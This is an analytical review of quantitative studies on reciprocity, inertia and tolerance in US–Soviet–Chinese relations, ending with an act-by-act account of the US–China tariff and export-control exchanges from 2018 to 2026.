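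*Comparative Reciprocity during the Cold War* (1997), a follow-up by the same researchers, examined the conditions under which the comparative model works best. One was that a state had recently departed from its usual behaviour. This is also when comparative reciprocity is easiest to confuse with a return to normal. A state that was unusually hostile last month will probably be less hostile this month whatever its rival does, and if it was also more hostile than its rival, the change will look like comparative reciprocity. Another condition partly addresses this problem, because comparative reciprocity was also more likely when it pulled a state away from its usual behaviour, which a return to normal cannot explain.

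### Changes over time

Joshua Goldstein's 1991 study of about forty years of relations found that the United States reciprocated more strongly than the Soviet Union overall. American reciprocity was consistent at first but became less so, while Soviet reciprocity became more consistent. Goldstein and Freeman added China to the analysis and described a relatively stable mix of routine and reciprocity.

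Schneider and colleagues provide a partial check on Soviet reciprocity. They estimated how much Soviet net cooperation changed with American net cooperation in the same month, separately for each presidency from 1948 to 1988. A t-ratio above about 2 means the coefficient is statistically distinguishable from zero.

| US president | Months | Coefficient on same-month US behaviour | t-ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
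| Truman (from 1948) | 60 | 0.56 | 8.57 |
| Eisenhower | 96 | 0.25 | 4.10 |
| Kennedy | 35 | 0.39 | 1.86 |
| Johnson | 61 | 0.03 | 0.27 |
| Nixon | 68 | 0.19 | 4.68 |
| Ford | 28 | 0.19 | 2.89 |
| Carter | 48 | 0.11 | 1.58 |
| Reagan | 96 | 0.46 | 5.10 |

The link was strongest under Truman, vanished under Johnson and was strong again under Reagan. These figures fit Goldstein's account of growing Soviet consistency only loosely. Reagan's presidency was also the only one in which American behaviour in the previous month mattered, with a coefficient of 0.21. Schneider and colleagues suggest that American firmness may have led Moscow to watch American moves more closely.

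I would not put much weight on the rise under Reagan.

The eight years include Mikhail Gorbachev's rise to power in March 1985, but the regression has no separate term for it. A lasting improvement on both sides would therefore raise the coefficient even if neither country was responding to the other month by month. Summits also inflate the coefficient because each meeting enters both countries' series at once. The Soviet series peaked in November 1985, the month of the Geneva summit. According to *Cold War Tango*, a study of superpower summits, leaders' time in office and job security influenced whether they wanted to meet more than strategic or economic concerns did. Some of the cooperation recorded during summits may therefore have had little to do with what the other side had just done.

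Ward and Rajmaira (1992) let each country's memory and reactivity vary over time between 1948 and 1988, rather than using fixed periods. They also estimated how cooperative or hostile successive leaders tended to be. Their results suggest that cooperation rose and hostility levelled off after 1985.

### How much hostility each side tolerated

All these models assume that a small provocation brings a small reply. In *The Limits of Reciprocity*, Lebovic (2003) instead asked how much hostility a state would absorb before retaliating. The study used COPDAB and WEIS data to estimate both superpowers' tolerance thresholds toward all their partners from 1948 to 1978 and toward each other from 1948 to 1991.

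The method was a probit model, which estimates the probability of a yes-or-no outcome, in this case whether a state retaliates. A simple version is:

P(retaliation) = Φ(a + bH − cC)

H is the hostility a state has just received, and C is its prior cooperation with the sender. Φ is the cumulative normal curve, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1 and turns zero into 0.5. If the threshold is the point at which retaliation becomes more likely than not, the expression in brackets equals zero there, which gives H = (cC − a)/b.

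With the invented values a = −2, b = 0.1 and c = 0.05, and no prior cooperation, the threshold is 20. The chance of retaliation is 16 per cent when hostility is 10 and 84 per cent when it is 30. Prior cooperation of 20 raises the threshold to 30 and lowers the chance of retaliation against hostility of 20 from 50 to 16 per cent.

A forecaster needs to know how steeply the probability of retaliation rises with hostility, as well as the threshold at which it reaches 50 per cent. With a = −10 and b = 0.5, the threshold without prior cooperation would still be 20, but hostility of 15 would almost never bring retaliation and hostility of 25 almost always would. With the original values, the chances of retaliation are 31 and 69 per cent.

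Lebovic found that both superpowers tolerated some hostility, but the United States tolerated much more. It tolerated hostile acts of varying intensity from a wide range of states, and Soviet hostility over long periods when the Soviet Union did not do the same. Crescenzi and colleagues note that the two sides' tolerant periods rarely coincided.

In Lebovic's realist explanation, which is based on power, a dominant state can ignore low-level challenges because they do not threaten its position. The United States tolerated such challenges from a wide range of states, most of them far weaker, which fits this explanation. It is less convincing for the Soviet Union, the one rival that could destroy the United States. Differences in reporting could also explain some of the apparent tolerance. If the press recorded routine Soviet denunciations more fully than minor American replies, the United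 States would look more patient than it was.

American tolerance is compatible with Goldstein's finding that the United States reciprocated more strongly. A state can ignore most minor provocations and respond strongly to serious ones, which gives it both a high threshold and a high average response. Goldstein's measure also includes responses to cooperation, which a tolerance threshold does not measure.

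Both superpowers were more tolerant of provocation from states they had been cooperating with. This could be because cooperation gives a government something to lose, because it makes a hostile act look like an exception, or simply because of inertia. Telling these explanations apart would require comparing periods with equal inertia but different histories of cooperation.

Tolerance can also be part of an exchange that both sides accept. *Who owes whom, how much, and when?* (2002) applies this idea to Russian–American relations from 1947 to 1997. It argues that two states can each be satisfied when their concessions are unequal in value or uneven in timing, but not when they are both. If so, a response coefficient well below 1 could reflect a working bargain.

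### How the Cold War ended

Scholars disagree about who was responding to whom when relations improved after 1985. The conventional view, as *The Reagan Reversal* summarises it, is that Gorbachev made Soviet policy more conciliatory and Washington followed. Others credit American pressure, including Reagan's military build-up, with forcing Moscow to change course. A related argument concerns Graduated Reciprocation in Tension Reduction (GRIT), a strategy proposed by the psychologist Charles Osgood in 1962. A state using GRIT announces a series of conciliatory steps and carries them out whatever the other side's immediate reaction, hoping to build trust until the other side starts to reciprocate.

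GRIT can work even if each reply is weak. In the earlier example of states A and B, the effect of a single act soon faded. But if A adds a friendly act worth +1 every period, A's score rises to a steady 2.5 and B's to 1.25, and both fall only when A stops. In *Three-Way Street*, Goldstein and Freeman simulated several strategies and found that a version of GRIT with steadily growing cooperation was the most effective. They described Soviet policy in the mid-1980s as a "super-version" of GRIT, but they did not test statistically whether it had caused the improvement in relations.

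Schneider and colleagues tried to separate the explanations with 504 months of COPDAB scores from 1948 to 1989. They modelled Soviet net cooperation toward the United States as depending on its own past, American behaviour in the same month and a handful of unusual months. They also included a permanent step in March 1985 for Gorbachev's arrival, which raised net cooperation by 34.8 points a month (t-ratio 3.18). COPDAB gives an accusation or verbal threat a weight of 16, so the increase is equivalent to about two fewer of them each month. No other change of Soviet leader had a permanent effect.

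The test of GRIT covered 21 Soviet proposals, from a freeze on missile deployments in April 1985 to a promise in April 1989 to stop producing weapons-grade uranium. Soviet behaviour was not detectably more cooperative in the months of those proposals. This is a poor test of whether GRIT worked, because it measures Soviet behaviour, while the theory is about whether the other side reciprocates. Soviet hostility in the same months also lowered the Soviet score, as when Soviet leaders accused the Reagan administration of inflexibility after Washington rejected the moratorium on nuclear tests. Event data are also badly suited to measuring a moratorium, because they record its announcement but not the months without tests that follow.

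The data also give little support to the case for American pressure. Schneider and colleagues found no significant shift in American behaviour when Reagan took office in January 1981, because the main downturn had come earlier, in the second half of Carter's term. If pressure had made the Soviet Union more cooperative within the same month, the coefficients by presidency would be negative, but they are all positive. This does not rule out an effect over several years, and Schneider and colleagues allow that persistent American firmness may have helped.

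The strongest evidence from event data that Gorbachev changed Soviet policy is the timing. Soviet behaviour improved abruptly around when he came to power, by more than American behaviour in the same month can explain. But dating the change to December 1984 fits the data almost as well as dating it to March 1985, when he became leader, although he was already chairing meetings in December while his predecessor was ill. Something else that changed at about the same time could also explain the improvement. For example, a failing economy could have led the Soviet leadership both to choose a reformer and to seek better relations with the United States. Event data would not show this because they record only what the two governments did to each other.

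## The triangle of the United States, the Soviet Union and China

A model of Washington and Moscow alone leaves out China, which changed sides during the Cold War. China was a Soviet ally when the Korean War began in 1950. Its troops fought Soviet troops on their border in 1969, and it hosted President Nixon in 1972. Joshua Goldstein and John Freeman put all three states into one model, first in *Three-Way Street* and then in their 1991 article.

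### Six series in one model

Three states make six directed dyads. Goldstein and Freeman added up the events in each by month, which gave them six series of net cooperation, and fitted a VAR in which every series can depend on the past of all six. With one lag and no constant, the equation for Soviet behaviour toward China is:

SC(t) = a·SC(t−1) + b·CS(t−1) + c·CA(t−1) + d·AC(t−1) + e·SA(t−1) + f·AS(t−1)

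The first letter is the actor and the second is the target, and A stands for the United States (America). The coefficient a measures Soviet inertia, and b measures the Soviet response to China. The other four coefficients measure triangular responses. For example, if c is negative, the Soviet Union becomes less friendly toward China after China has been friendly toward the United States.

The full model has 24 possible triangular responses, four in each equation. At the usual 5 per cent level, about one (24 × 0.05 = 1.2) would look significant by chance even if no state responded to what the other two did to each other. Goldstein and Freeman reduced this risk somewhat by using three data sets: COPDAB, WEIS and Richard Ashley's collection for his own study of the three powers. This helps less for the early years because WEIS starts in 1966, too late to check COPDAB's results on the Korean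 War or the Sino-Soviet alliance.

They also tested whether the coefficients changed over time, because ignoring such changes can make states appear to reciprocate when they do not. Suppose two states' scores toward each other average +5 for ten years and −5 for the next ten. Within each decade, the monthly scores vary randomly around the average with a standard deviation of 5, and neither state responds to the other. A VAR fitted to all twenty years would give each state an inertia and a response coefficient of about one-third, but both would be about zero if the VAR were fitted to each decade separately.

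Crescenzi and colleagues report that Goldstein and Freeman found two periods of stable reciprocity, one from the mid-1950s to the late 1960s and the other from the early 1970s to the early 1980s. The breaks coincide with the wars in Korea, Vietnam and Afghanistan, when hostility among the three countries peaked. The breaks also roughly match changes of Soviet leader and of the party in the White House.

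The earlier period contains the Sino-Soviet split. Moscow withdrew its advisers from China in 1960, and by 1969 the two countries were close to war. If their relations dropped from one level to another, as in the example, some of the inertia and reciprocity estimated for this pair could be spurious. Dividing the period again at 1960 would help, but five years provide only 60 months of data, and each equation has 25 coefficients if the model uses four lags.

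### Who responded to whom

All three states showed inertia and reciprocated, but they returned less than they received. Goldstein later used these results to build a formal model in *Great-Power Cooperation Under Conditions of Limited Reciprocity* (1995), which described the pattern as "weak reciprocal responses and strong inertia".

Weak responses combined with strong inertia produce a slow reply. If states A and B each have an inertia of 0.8 and a response coefficient of 0.1 (invented values), and A commits an act scored −10, B's score falls to −1 in the first month. It keeps falling to about −2.1 in the fifth month, because B retains most of its earlier hostility while A's continuing hostility adds more. After a year it is still at −1.3. Anyone who looked for retaliation only in the month after the act would find a tenth of the provocation returned and miss the stronger hostility that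 followed.

None of the three states gave an inverse response, so on average pressure from one power did not make another more cooperative. This counts against the view that harshness wins concessions from a great-power rival. But monthly totals can miss quick concessions. President Kennedy announced the blockade of Cuba on 22 October 1962, and Nikita Khrushchev agreed to remove the missiles on 28 October. A VAR with monthly lags cannot detect this response, one of the best-known cases of a great power backing down under pressure, because both events fell in the same month.

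Triangular responses appeared only between the Soviet Union and China. When American relations with both improved, hostility between the two rose. Crescenzi and colleagues interpret this as each communist power punishing the other for cooperating with Washington, and infer that the United States was the most influential of the three. Bilateral reciprocity would then worsen relations further. If Moscow punished Beijing for receiving an American visitor, Beijing would retaliate, even though neither had started with a complaint about how the other had treated it.

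The causation could also run the other way. After the border clashes of 1969, Chinese leaders had good reason to seek an opening to the United States, so hostility with Moscow may have caused the friendship with Washington. A VAR can show which came first only if the response is public and falls within the model's lags. Nixon's visit came almost three years after the clashes, and Henry Kissinger prepared it on a secret trip in July 1971.

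News coverage could also bias the results, because WEIS is based on the *New York Times*, which had no bureau in Beijing in those years. If its editors gave more space to Sino-Soviet quarrels when the United States was dealing with both countries, the data would show a triangular response even if none had occurred. Agreement with COPDAB, which draws on many more sources, eases this concern somewhat.

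From month to month, Soviet behaviour toward the United States did not regularly follow what went on between the United States and China. Many people believed that Nixon's opening to China frightened Moscow into better relations with Washington. The Soviet leadership did host Nixon three months after the Beijing trip, and perhaps the opening worked that once. Triangular responses seem to be uncommon elsewhere too. *Reciprocity, Triangularity, and Cooperation in the Middle East, 1979-97* (Goldstein, Pevehouse and colleagues, 2001) found significant responses to American actions in only a few of 12 Middle Eastern dyads.

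### Six attempts to improve relations

A VAR describes average behaviour, and most months in the Cold War were routine. *Three-Way Street* therefore also follows six deliberate attempts to improve relations, one for each directed dyad.

| Date | Initiative | From and to | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 1955 | Zhou Enlai's offer of talks at the Bandung conference | China to US | Ambassadors began talks in August but achieved little |
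| January 1957 | Zhou's trip to Eastern Europe | China to Soviet Union | The alliance held for a while, then broke down in public by 1960 |
| October 1966 | Lyndon Johnson's gestures of goodwill | US to Soviet Union | A summit in June 1967; the Soviet invasion of Czechoslovakia in 1968 delayed arms talks |
| February 1972 | Nixon's visit to China | US to China | Liaison offices in 1973 and full diplomatic relations in 1979 |
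| July 1985 | Mikhail Gorbachev's moratorium on nuclear tests | Soviet Union to US | The United States went on testing; Soviet tests resumed in February 1987 |
| July 1986 | Gorbachev's Vladivostok speech | Soviet Union to China | Border talks resumed in February 1987; Gorbachev visited Beijing in May 1989 |

Goldstein and Freeman described the overall course of relations as "two steps forward, one step back". The table fits that description reasonably well, but it covers six famous initiatives, and a friendly move that nobody noticed would probably not be included. The delays also matter, because China and the United States took seven years to get from Nixon's visit to full diplomatic relations, far longer than the lags of any monthly VAR.

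They also thought that the three powers had built a limited regime of reciprocity, and forecast no return to major hostility. The forecast was wrong for Washington and Moscow, as the record of 2022 shows. Their own results gave grounds for caution, because the pattern of responses broke at each of three major wars.

### Reacting to what the other side will do

McGinnis and Williams (1989), in *Change and Stability in Superpower Rivalry*, argue that each superpower planned ahead and responded to what it expected its rival to do. Within each country, people arguing over policy cite the threats they expect and the economic cost of meeting them. McGinnis and Williams call this process sophisticated reaction. They think it leads each state, despite its domestic disagreements, to act roughly like a single rational actor with rational expectations, meaning forecasts that use all the available information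 and so have no predictable errors.

If they are right, two states can be closely linked without any lagged response. Suppose B always sets its hostility at half of what it expects from A. In January B learns that A will deploy missiles in June, which will lower A's score by 8. B's own score falls by 4 at once. By the time A deploys the missiles, B has already adjusted, so a researcher would find no response to the deployment.

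McGinnis and Williams estimated VARs with American and Soviet military spending, diplomatic hostility between the two countries, and US gross national product, then traced the effects of a wide range of shocks. The rivalry was stable, so shocks did not set off a runaway arms race. Military spending did move in cycles after a shock, and the American cycle was shorter than the Soviet one.

Cycles of unequal length can mislead anyone who studies a short period. If American spending rose and fell every 6 years and Soviet spending every 10, and both peaked in the same year, they would be moving in opposite directions 7 or 8 years later and back in step after 15. A study of only a few years could therefore find either reciprocity or an inverse response, depending on which years it covered.

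In their 1991 article, Goldstein and Freeman compared the newer theory of rational expectations with two simpler accounts, bureaucratic routine, which would show up as inertia, and reciprocity. They found a stable mix of inertia and reciprocity, which they took as evidence against rational expectations. Their criticism about the neglect of China also applies to McGinnis and Williams, whose model cannot separate Soviet forces facing China from those facing NATO.

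I do not think a lagged response can settle the question, because anticipation often produces one.

Suppose A's inertia is 0.8, and B again answers with half of what it expects from A. If B knows only A's past behaviour, its best forecast of A's score is 0.8 times A's score last month, so B's own score is 0.4 times A's score last month. The VAR therefore gives a response coefficient of 0.4. It would give the same coefficient if B made no forecast and returned 0.4 times whatever it received out of habit.

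The two accounts make different predictions when A's behaviour changes. If A's inertia fell to 0.4, making its hostile spells shorter, a forward-looking B would expect less hostility to follow each hostile month. Its response coefficient would drop to 0.2, while a habitual reciprocator's would stay at 0.4. The best test is therefore whether B's responses change when A's policy does. Response patterns were stable for a decade or more at a time, which favours habit. But they broke at about the times when leaders and parties changed, which is when forward-looking governments should have revised their expectations. Wars also broke out or escalated at about those times, so we cannot tell from the breaks which account is right.

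Both accounts may also be right about different kinds of behaviour. A defence ministry has to guess what weapons its rival will have years from now, whereas a foreign ministry can respond to an insult after it happens. McGinnis and Williams included hostility as well as military spending, but Goldstein and Freeman's event data consist mostly of diplomatic behaviour. Domestic politics can prolong either kind. *Compound Dilemmas*, a later book on the same rivalry, examines how such an expensive arms race kept broad public support in the United States. Such support makes policy slow to change, largely regardless of the latest Soviet move.

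### A balance to which behaviour returns

Sheen Rajmaira and Michael Ward studied the same three states in 1990 and disagreed with Goldstein and Freeman about the short run. They thought researchers were using reciprocity to mean two things, an immediate reply and a lasting norm, and that the evidence for immediate replies was surprisingly weak. Foreign-policy bureaucracies are slow, so monthly tit for tat would be odd. According to Crescenzi and colleagues, Rajmaira and Ward found that each state's behaviour depended mainly on its own past. They also found a long-run balance between rivals. A crisis could push behaviour away from this balance, but the states then returned to it, and over the years the two sides' behaviour rose and fell together.

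An error-correction model describes this kind of movement. It assumes that there is a normal gap between two series, and estimates how much of any departure from that gap each side removes in the next period. Rajmaira and Ward found that, leaving past behaviour aside, the Soviet Union tended to send the United States more hostility than it received. So let the normal Soviet score, S, be 2 points below the American score, A. The departure from balance is then D = S − A + 2. Suppose the Soviet Union removes 20 per cent of the departure each month and the United States removes 5 per cent:

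S(t) − S(t−1) = −0.2D(t−1)

A(t) − A(t−1) = 0.05D(t−1)

The two start in balance at 0 and −2. A Soviet act then lowers the Soviet score to −10.

| Month | US toward Soviet Union | Soviet Union toward US | Departure from balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the act | 0 | −2 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | −10 | −8 |
| 1 | −0.4 | −8.4 | −6 |
| 2 | −0.7 | −7.2 | −4.5 |
| 3 | −0.9 | −6.3 | −3.4 |
| Eventually | −1.6 | −3.6 | 0 |

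The normal gap of 2 points returns, but both states remain 1.6 points more hostile than before until something else happens. Most of the correction comes from the Soviet Union becoming less hostile. The American score falls by only 0.4 points in the first month after an 8-point provocation, a change that would be very hard to distinguish from zero in noisy monthly data.

The same history can support both papers because an error-correction model is a VAR written differently. Substituting for D and rearranging gives:

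A(t) = 0.95A(t−1) + 0.05S(t−1) + 0.1

S(t) = 0.8S(t−1) + 0.2A(t−1) − 0.4

Someone who started from these equations would report strong inertia and weak reciprocity, as Goldstein and Freeman did. Rajmaira and Ward add a separate term for each side's reaction to the other's latest change. That term is zero in the example, so they would report a long-run balance but no short-run reciprocity. Neither report would be mistaken, because "reciprocity" would refer to a different part of the same equation in each.

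The two ideas sometimes predict different responses. Suppose the Soviet Union has been unusually friendly, with a score 5 points above its normal level relative to the United States, and a hostile act then lowers its score by 5. The score is now back at its normal level, so an American government that only corrects departures from that level would not change its behavior, while one that reacts to the latest change would become more hostile.

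The models also differ on whether the effects of an act ever disappear. In the example, both scores are permanently lower. In a VAR whose largest eigenvalue is 0.97, about half of the common shift would be gone after two years. This difference is hard to detect because dozens of other events will have moved both series by then.

Rajmaira and Ward's failure to find short-run responses has other possible explanations. Klinenberg, Berman and Klor (2024) warn in *Timing is Everything* that a VAR with fixed intervals can miss delayed responses when a side answers one act within a day and another after a month. Two series could also move together because of changes in news coverage rather than a norm.

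The balance can move. Rajmaira and Ward found that immediate reactions mattered less as the norm became established. The shift after Gorbachev came to power, which Ward and Rajmaira described in 1992, is a harder case. An error-correction model with a fixed balance would have treated an improvement on the Soviet side as a temporary departure from that balance. At the speeds in the example, the two states together would have closed 97 per cent of the gap within a year, with the Soviet Union giving up most of its new friendliness. A forecaster using the model in 1985 would have had to judge whether the change under Gorbachev was temporary or lasting, with no evidence in the earlier data to settle the question.

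Rajmaira (1997) found a similar result for India and Pakistan. Their relations followed a diffuse, stable long-term pattern that absorbed the short tit-for-tat exchanges people usually describe, and long memories shaped what each side expected of the other. The effect of a single friendly gesture will therefore probably fade, because both governments return to their normal level of hostility. Rajmaira suggested that the two countries cooperate on less important matters first and hope that cooperation spreads, rather than trade concessions for a reduction in conflict.

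## US–China relations since the Cold War

Joshua Goldstein's 1995 model of US–China relations, *Great-Power Cooperation Under Conditions of Limited Reciprocity*, starts from the Cold War finding that great powers return less than they receive. As Crescenzi and colleagues report, Goldstein found that partial reciprocity is nearly as effective as full reciprocity at promoting cooperation in most situations resembling the Prisoner's Dilemma, as long as states care enough about the future. This is surprising because tit for tat deters hostility by punishing it, and a state that returns only a tenth of what it receives seems to punish hostility only weakly.

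### Why a partial reply can be enough

Goldstein let each state choose any point on a scale from conflict to cooperation. He used the Cold War estimates to predict how the other side would respond and asked which policy would produce the best outcome.

A simpler model than Goldstein's shows the logic. Suppose each extra unit of hostility gains state A an amount g, and each unit it receives costs it h. State B has a response coefficient r and inertia ρ, so it answers one unit of hostility with r next month, rρ the month after, then rρ² and so on. A gives next month's gains and losses a weight of δ relative to this month's. The total cost of B's reply to A is then hrδ/(1 − δρ), and extra hostility does not pay if this exceeds g, which means:

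r > (g/h) × (1 − δρ)/δ

If g is 1 and h is 2 (invented values), B needs these response coefficients to deter A:

| A's weight on next month (δ) | B's inertia (ρ) | Response coefficient needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0 | 0.51 |
| 0.99 | 0.8 | 0.11 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.60 |

If state A is patient, it cares about the total response, so state B has to return about half of what it receives but can do so at once or over a year. An impatient A ignores most of a slow reply, so B has to retaliate more strongly. Goldstein's model likewise implies that a stable government can be deterred by returning a small fraction of what it did, while deterring one that does not expect to last takes a large fraction.

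The weak point is that A has to recognize the reply as a response to its own actions. If the reply is slow, A may attribute it to something else by the time most of it arrives.

### An inverse response in the 1970s

*Rationality in International Relations* (Langlois and Langlois 1996) models both states as choosing their responses strategically. In the model, each state uses a "countervailing" strategy, which adjusts gradually to the other's behaviour and leaves the other nothing to gain by changing its own strategy. The paper compares this model with one in which the two states coordinate on a path and punish any departure from it. Monthly data for 1972 to 1988 supported the countervailing model.

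The pattern changed in about 1979, when China began opening its economy. Before then, the United States responded inversely to Chinese initiatives, which Goldstein and Freeman had not found in their longer periods. In the 1980s both countries responded positively to each other, as in a Prisoner's Dilemma. Langlois and Langlois explain the earlier inverse response by inferring what China wanted. In the game that fits the data, China did best when neither side cooperated, and it preferred American non-cooperation whether or not it cooperated itself, so American friendliness was a penalty for Chinese hostility.

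This account is ingenious but hard to believe of a government that had just hosted Nixon. Langlois and Langlois estimated the payoffs from the same behaviour they were trying to explain, which makes it easy to find payoffs that fit. They note, however, that negative estimates for both sides would have refuted their account. A simpler explanation is that Washington wanted normal relations and kept pursuing them during periods of Chinese criticism.

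### Machine-coded evidence from the 1990s onward

Neither model uses data from after the Cold War. The longest later series comes from a conference paper by Plithides and Tsai (2022), *Testing Power Transition Theory Using Time Series Trends*. They took 26,564 Chinese actions toward the United States from ICEWS, covering January 1994 to January 2022, and averaged their scores by week. They found a sharp break in August 2017, after which Chinese behaviour grew steadily more hostile. They attribute the break to China reaching 80 per cent of American power that year, the point at which power transition theory expects a dissatisfied challenger to start causing trouble.

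But the confidence interval for the break runs from about the end of November 2016 to the first week of 2018, a period that includes Donald Trump's inauguration. The test uses only Chinese behaviour over time. Suppose China's inertia is 0.4 and its response coefficient is 0.3 throughout. A lasting fall of 2 points in the American score would eventually lower the Chinese score by 0.3 × 2/(1 − 0.4) = 1 point, and the test could show a break even though China was responding to the United States exactly as before.

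Plithides and Tsai do include earlier American behaviour in a later regression. They report that China's inertia was indistinguishable from zero before the break and substantial after it, but they omit the coefficient for American behaviour, which would measure reciprocity. The weekly averages are also open to doubt because they show Chinese behaviour toward Taiwan improving after 2017, contrary to press reports and most scholarship. Plithides and Tsai suggest that observers may be biased, but a more likely explanation is that routine events outweigh serious ones in the averages, as they do in GDELT's. Their projection that Chinese diplomacy toward the United States will consist entirely of threats or uses of force by 2070 is best ignored.

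A series based on one country's press may also reflect that country's view of who started a dispute. To address this, Baggott's dissertation plan, *Testing the Security Dilemma in US-China Relations, 1949-2011*, proposed two sets of events, one from *New York Times* articles with "China" in the title and the other from *People's Daily* articles with "United States" in the title. If both sets show China responding to an American act, bias in either newspaper is a less likely explanation. The plan included a VAR to test for reciprocity but gave no results.

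Her later work, summarised in Brookings' *Diversionary aggression in Chinese foreign policy*, instead examines how much Chinese hostility has domestic causes, using more than 3,000 dated interactions from 1990 to 2010. When the Shanghai stock market fell by 5 to 15 per cent, which hurt the investments of China's elite, the government was twice as likely to start a dispute with the United States. Such diversion may account for up to 40 per cent of the conflict that China initiated. In the month after these disputes, China quadrupled its diplomacy, almost always in private.

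This could make the results of a vector autoregression (VAR) badly misleading. If Washington retaliates against a diversionary dispute and Beijing turns friendly a month later, as it had already planned, the data will show American hostility followed by Chinese cooperation. That looks like an inverse response, and an American official could wrongly conclude that pressure works.

The two explanations are hard to separate, as the events of early 2010 show. *Relax, Tensors Are Here* (2015) plots monthly ICEWS scores and finds a peak in Chinese verbal hostility toward the United States that February. Washington had announced a large arms sale to Taiwan at the end of January, and President Obama met the Dalai Lama on 18 February, so the peak could be retaliation. But the Shanghai market was also falling, and lost a third of its value between January and July, so both causes may have contributed.

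For 2023 to 2026, there appear to be no published event-data estimates of how strongly the two governments respond to each other, although data are available. Pang's *GDELT US-China Bilateral Events Database* contains 1.77 million events up to April 2026, scored separately in each direction, but no response coefficients. *China, DIME and innovative deterrence methodology* covers only one direction, Chinese public statements in reaction to American, UN and non-governmental measures, and ends in December 2022. *Modeling U.S. Attitudes Toward China via an Event-Steered Multi-Agent Simulator* (2026) uses recent events to simulate what Americans think of China, not how the governments respond to each other.

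### The tariff exchanges, act by act

Tariffs provide a clearer record because governments publish the rate, the goods and the date. The table lists the main exchanges by the date each side announced its measure. Beijing is 12 or 13 hours ahead of Washington, so a response dated one day later can have come only a few hours later.

| Act | Reply | Delay (days) | Size of reply against act |
|---|---|---|---|
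| 3 April 2018: US lists goods for a 25% tariff | 4 April: China does the same | 1 | $50bn against $50bn |
| 17 September 2018: US, 10% | 18 September: China, 5–10% | 1 | $60bn against $200bn |
| 10 May 2019: US raises that 10% to 25% | 13 May: China raises its rates to as much as 25% | 3 | $60bn against $200bn |
| 1 August 2019: US, 10% on most remaining goods | 23 August: China, 5–10% | 22 | $75bn against $300bn |
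| 23 August 2019: China's tariffs above | 23 August: US adds 5 points to existing and planned tariffs | 0 | $550bn against $75bn |
| 1 February 2025: US, 10% on all goods | 4 February: China, 10–15% on fuels, machinery and some vehicles | 3 | Some goods against all |
| 4 March 2025: US, another 10% on all goods | 4 March: China, 10–15% on farm goods | 0 | Some goods against all |
| 2 April 2025: US, 34% on all goods | 4 April: China, 34% on all goods | 2 | 34 points against 34 |
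| 4 April 2025: China's 34% | 8 April: US adds 50 points | 4 | 50 points against 34 |
| 8 April 2025: US adds 50 points | 9 April: China adds 50 points | 1 | 50 points against 50 |
| 9 April 2025: China's 50 points | 9 April: US adds 41 points | 0 | 41 points against 50 |
| 9 April 2025: US adds 41 points | 11 April: China adds 41 points | 2 | 41 points against 41 |
| 29 September 2025: US extends export restrictions to firms at least half owned by listed companies | 9 October: China announces new rare-earth controls | 10 | No common measure |
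| 9 October 2025: China's rare-earth controls | 10 October: US threatens a further 100% tariff | 1 | No common measure |

Half the replies came within a day, and 13 of the 14 came in the same calendar month as the act. A monthly VAR would therefore detect almost none of them as lagged responses.

Whether China matched American tariffs depends on whether they are measured by the value of the goods covered or by share of trade. In September 2018, China's new tariffs covered goods worth 30 per cent as much as those covered by the new American tariffs. But China bought only about $130bn of American goods in 2017, while the United States bought about $505bn of Chinese goods. The Chinese list covered 46 per cent of imports from the United States, and the American list covered 40 per cent of imports from China. By share of trade, China therefore responded with slightly more than it received, though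 at lower rates on some goods. It also had few American goods left to tax.

In April 2025, China matched three successive US tariff increases point for point, a response coefficient of exactly 1 each time. Measured by value, the coefficient was about a third, because a 34 per cent tariff at 2024 trade levels comes to roughly $149bn on Chinese goods and $49bn on American ones. That week therefore fits the finding that great powers return less than they receive if tariffs are measured by value, but not if they are measured by rate.

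The United States did not match China's tariff increases. It answered an increase of 34 percentage points with one of 50, then an increase of 50 with one of 41. Because China matched each American increase, the first American reply, nearly one and a half times the Chinese increase, was enough to turn the exchange into a spiral.

On 11 April 2025, China raised its tariff rate to 125 per cent and announced that American goods could no longer sell in China at that level and that it would ignore further American increases. The total American rate on most Chinese goods was then 145 per cent, which included 20 points from February and March that China had never matched across the board. An outsider extrapolating from the previous week would have expected China to match any further increase.

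### From matching tariffs to targeted controls

China was already turning to measures other than tariffs. On 3 December 2024, one day after new American controls on semiconductors, it banned exports of gallium, germanium and some other minerals to the United States, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). *China's Comprehensive Retaliation Against U.S. Tariffs* (Jin, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) reports that China's reply on 4 April 2025 also included rare-earth restrictions and the listing of American defence and technology firms. The Swedish Institute of International Affairs (2025) judged China's retaliation in the first half of 2025 more forceful than in 2018–2020, partly because of such measures.

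These measures make sense for a country that imports much less than it exports. Medeiros and Polk (2025) expected China to inflict "highly targeted damage" on a few prominent American firms and industries to gain bargaining power. A ban on gallium can't be converted into percentage points of tariff, so comparing the value of each side's measures is no longer a meaningful test of reciprocity. Their timing can still be compared, and Luck and Gray, in *The Hidden Risk of Rising U.S.-PRC Tensions*, found that Chinese controls on minerals often followed an American measure within days.

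A state can respond quickly to another's action with measures it had already planned. Cui notes in *Facts and Analysis of the Recent U.S.–China Dispute over Export Controls* that China's October 2025 measures came ten days after the American ownership rule. Eight of those days were a public holiday in China, and one of the announcements extended Chinese controls to rare-earth items overseas for the first time. Officials had probably drafted much of the package before the American rule appeared, so the rule may explain the timing of China's measures better than their content. Medeiros and Polk also thought Beijing might be starting to use export controls for its own economic security as well as for retaliation.

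Reciprocity is harder to detect in cooperation than in escalation. On 12 May 2025 the two governments announced that they would both cut their recent tariffs to 10 per cent, and at the end of October they agreed to suspend the ownership rule and the new rare-earth controls for a year. Negotiators matched the sizes and dates of these concessions, so neither agreement shows how one government would respond if the other made a concession on its own.

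A better test may come from the US Supreme Court, which struck down the tariffs that Trump had imposed under emergency powers. The ruling changed American behaviour for reasons of domestic law, so it comes close to an outside shock to the relationship. If China cut its own tariffs afterwards, it would be hard to argue that a Chinese concession had caused the American one. The test is not clean, because Washington began trying to replace the tariffs, which gave Beijing good reason to treat the cut as temporary. Washington opened two investigations on 12 March 2026, and China Briefing's *US-China tariff rates 2025* reports that one of them led to a proposed 12.5 per cent tariff on China in June.

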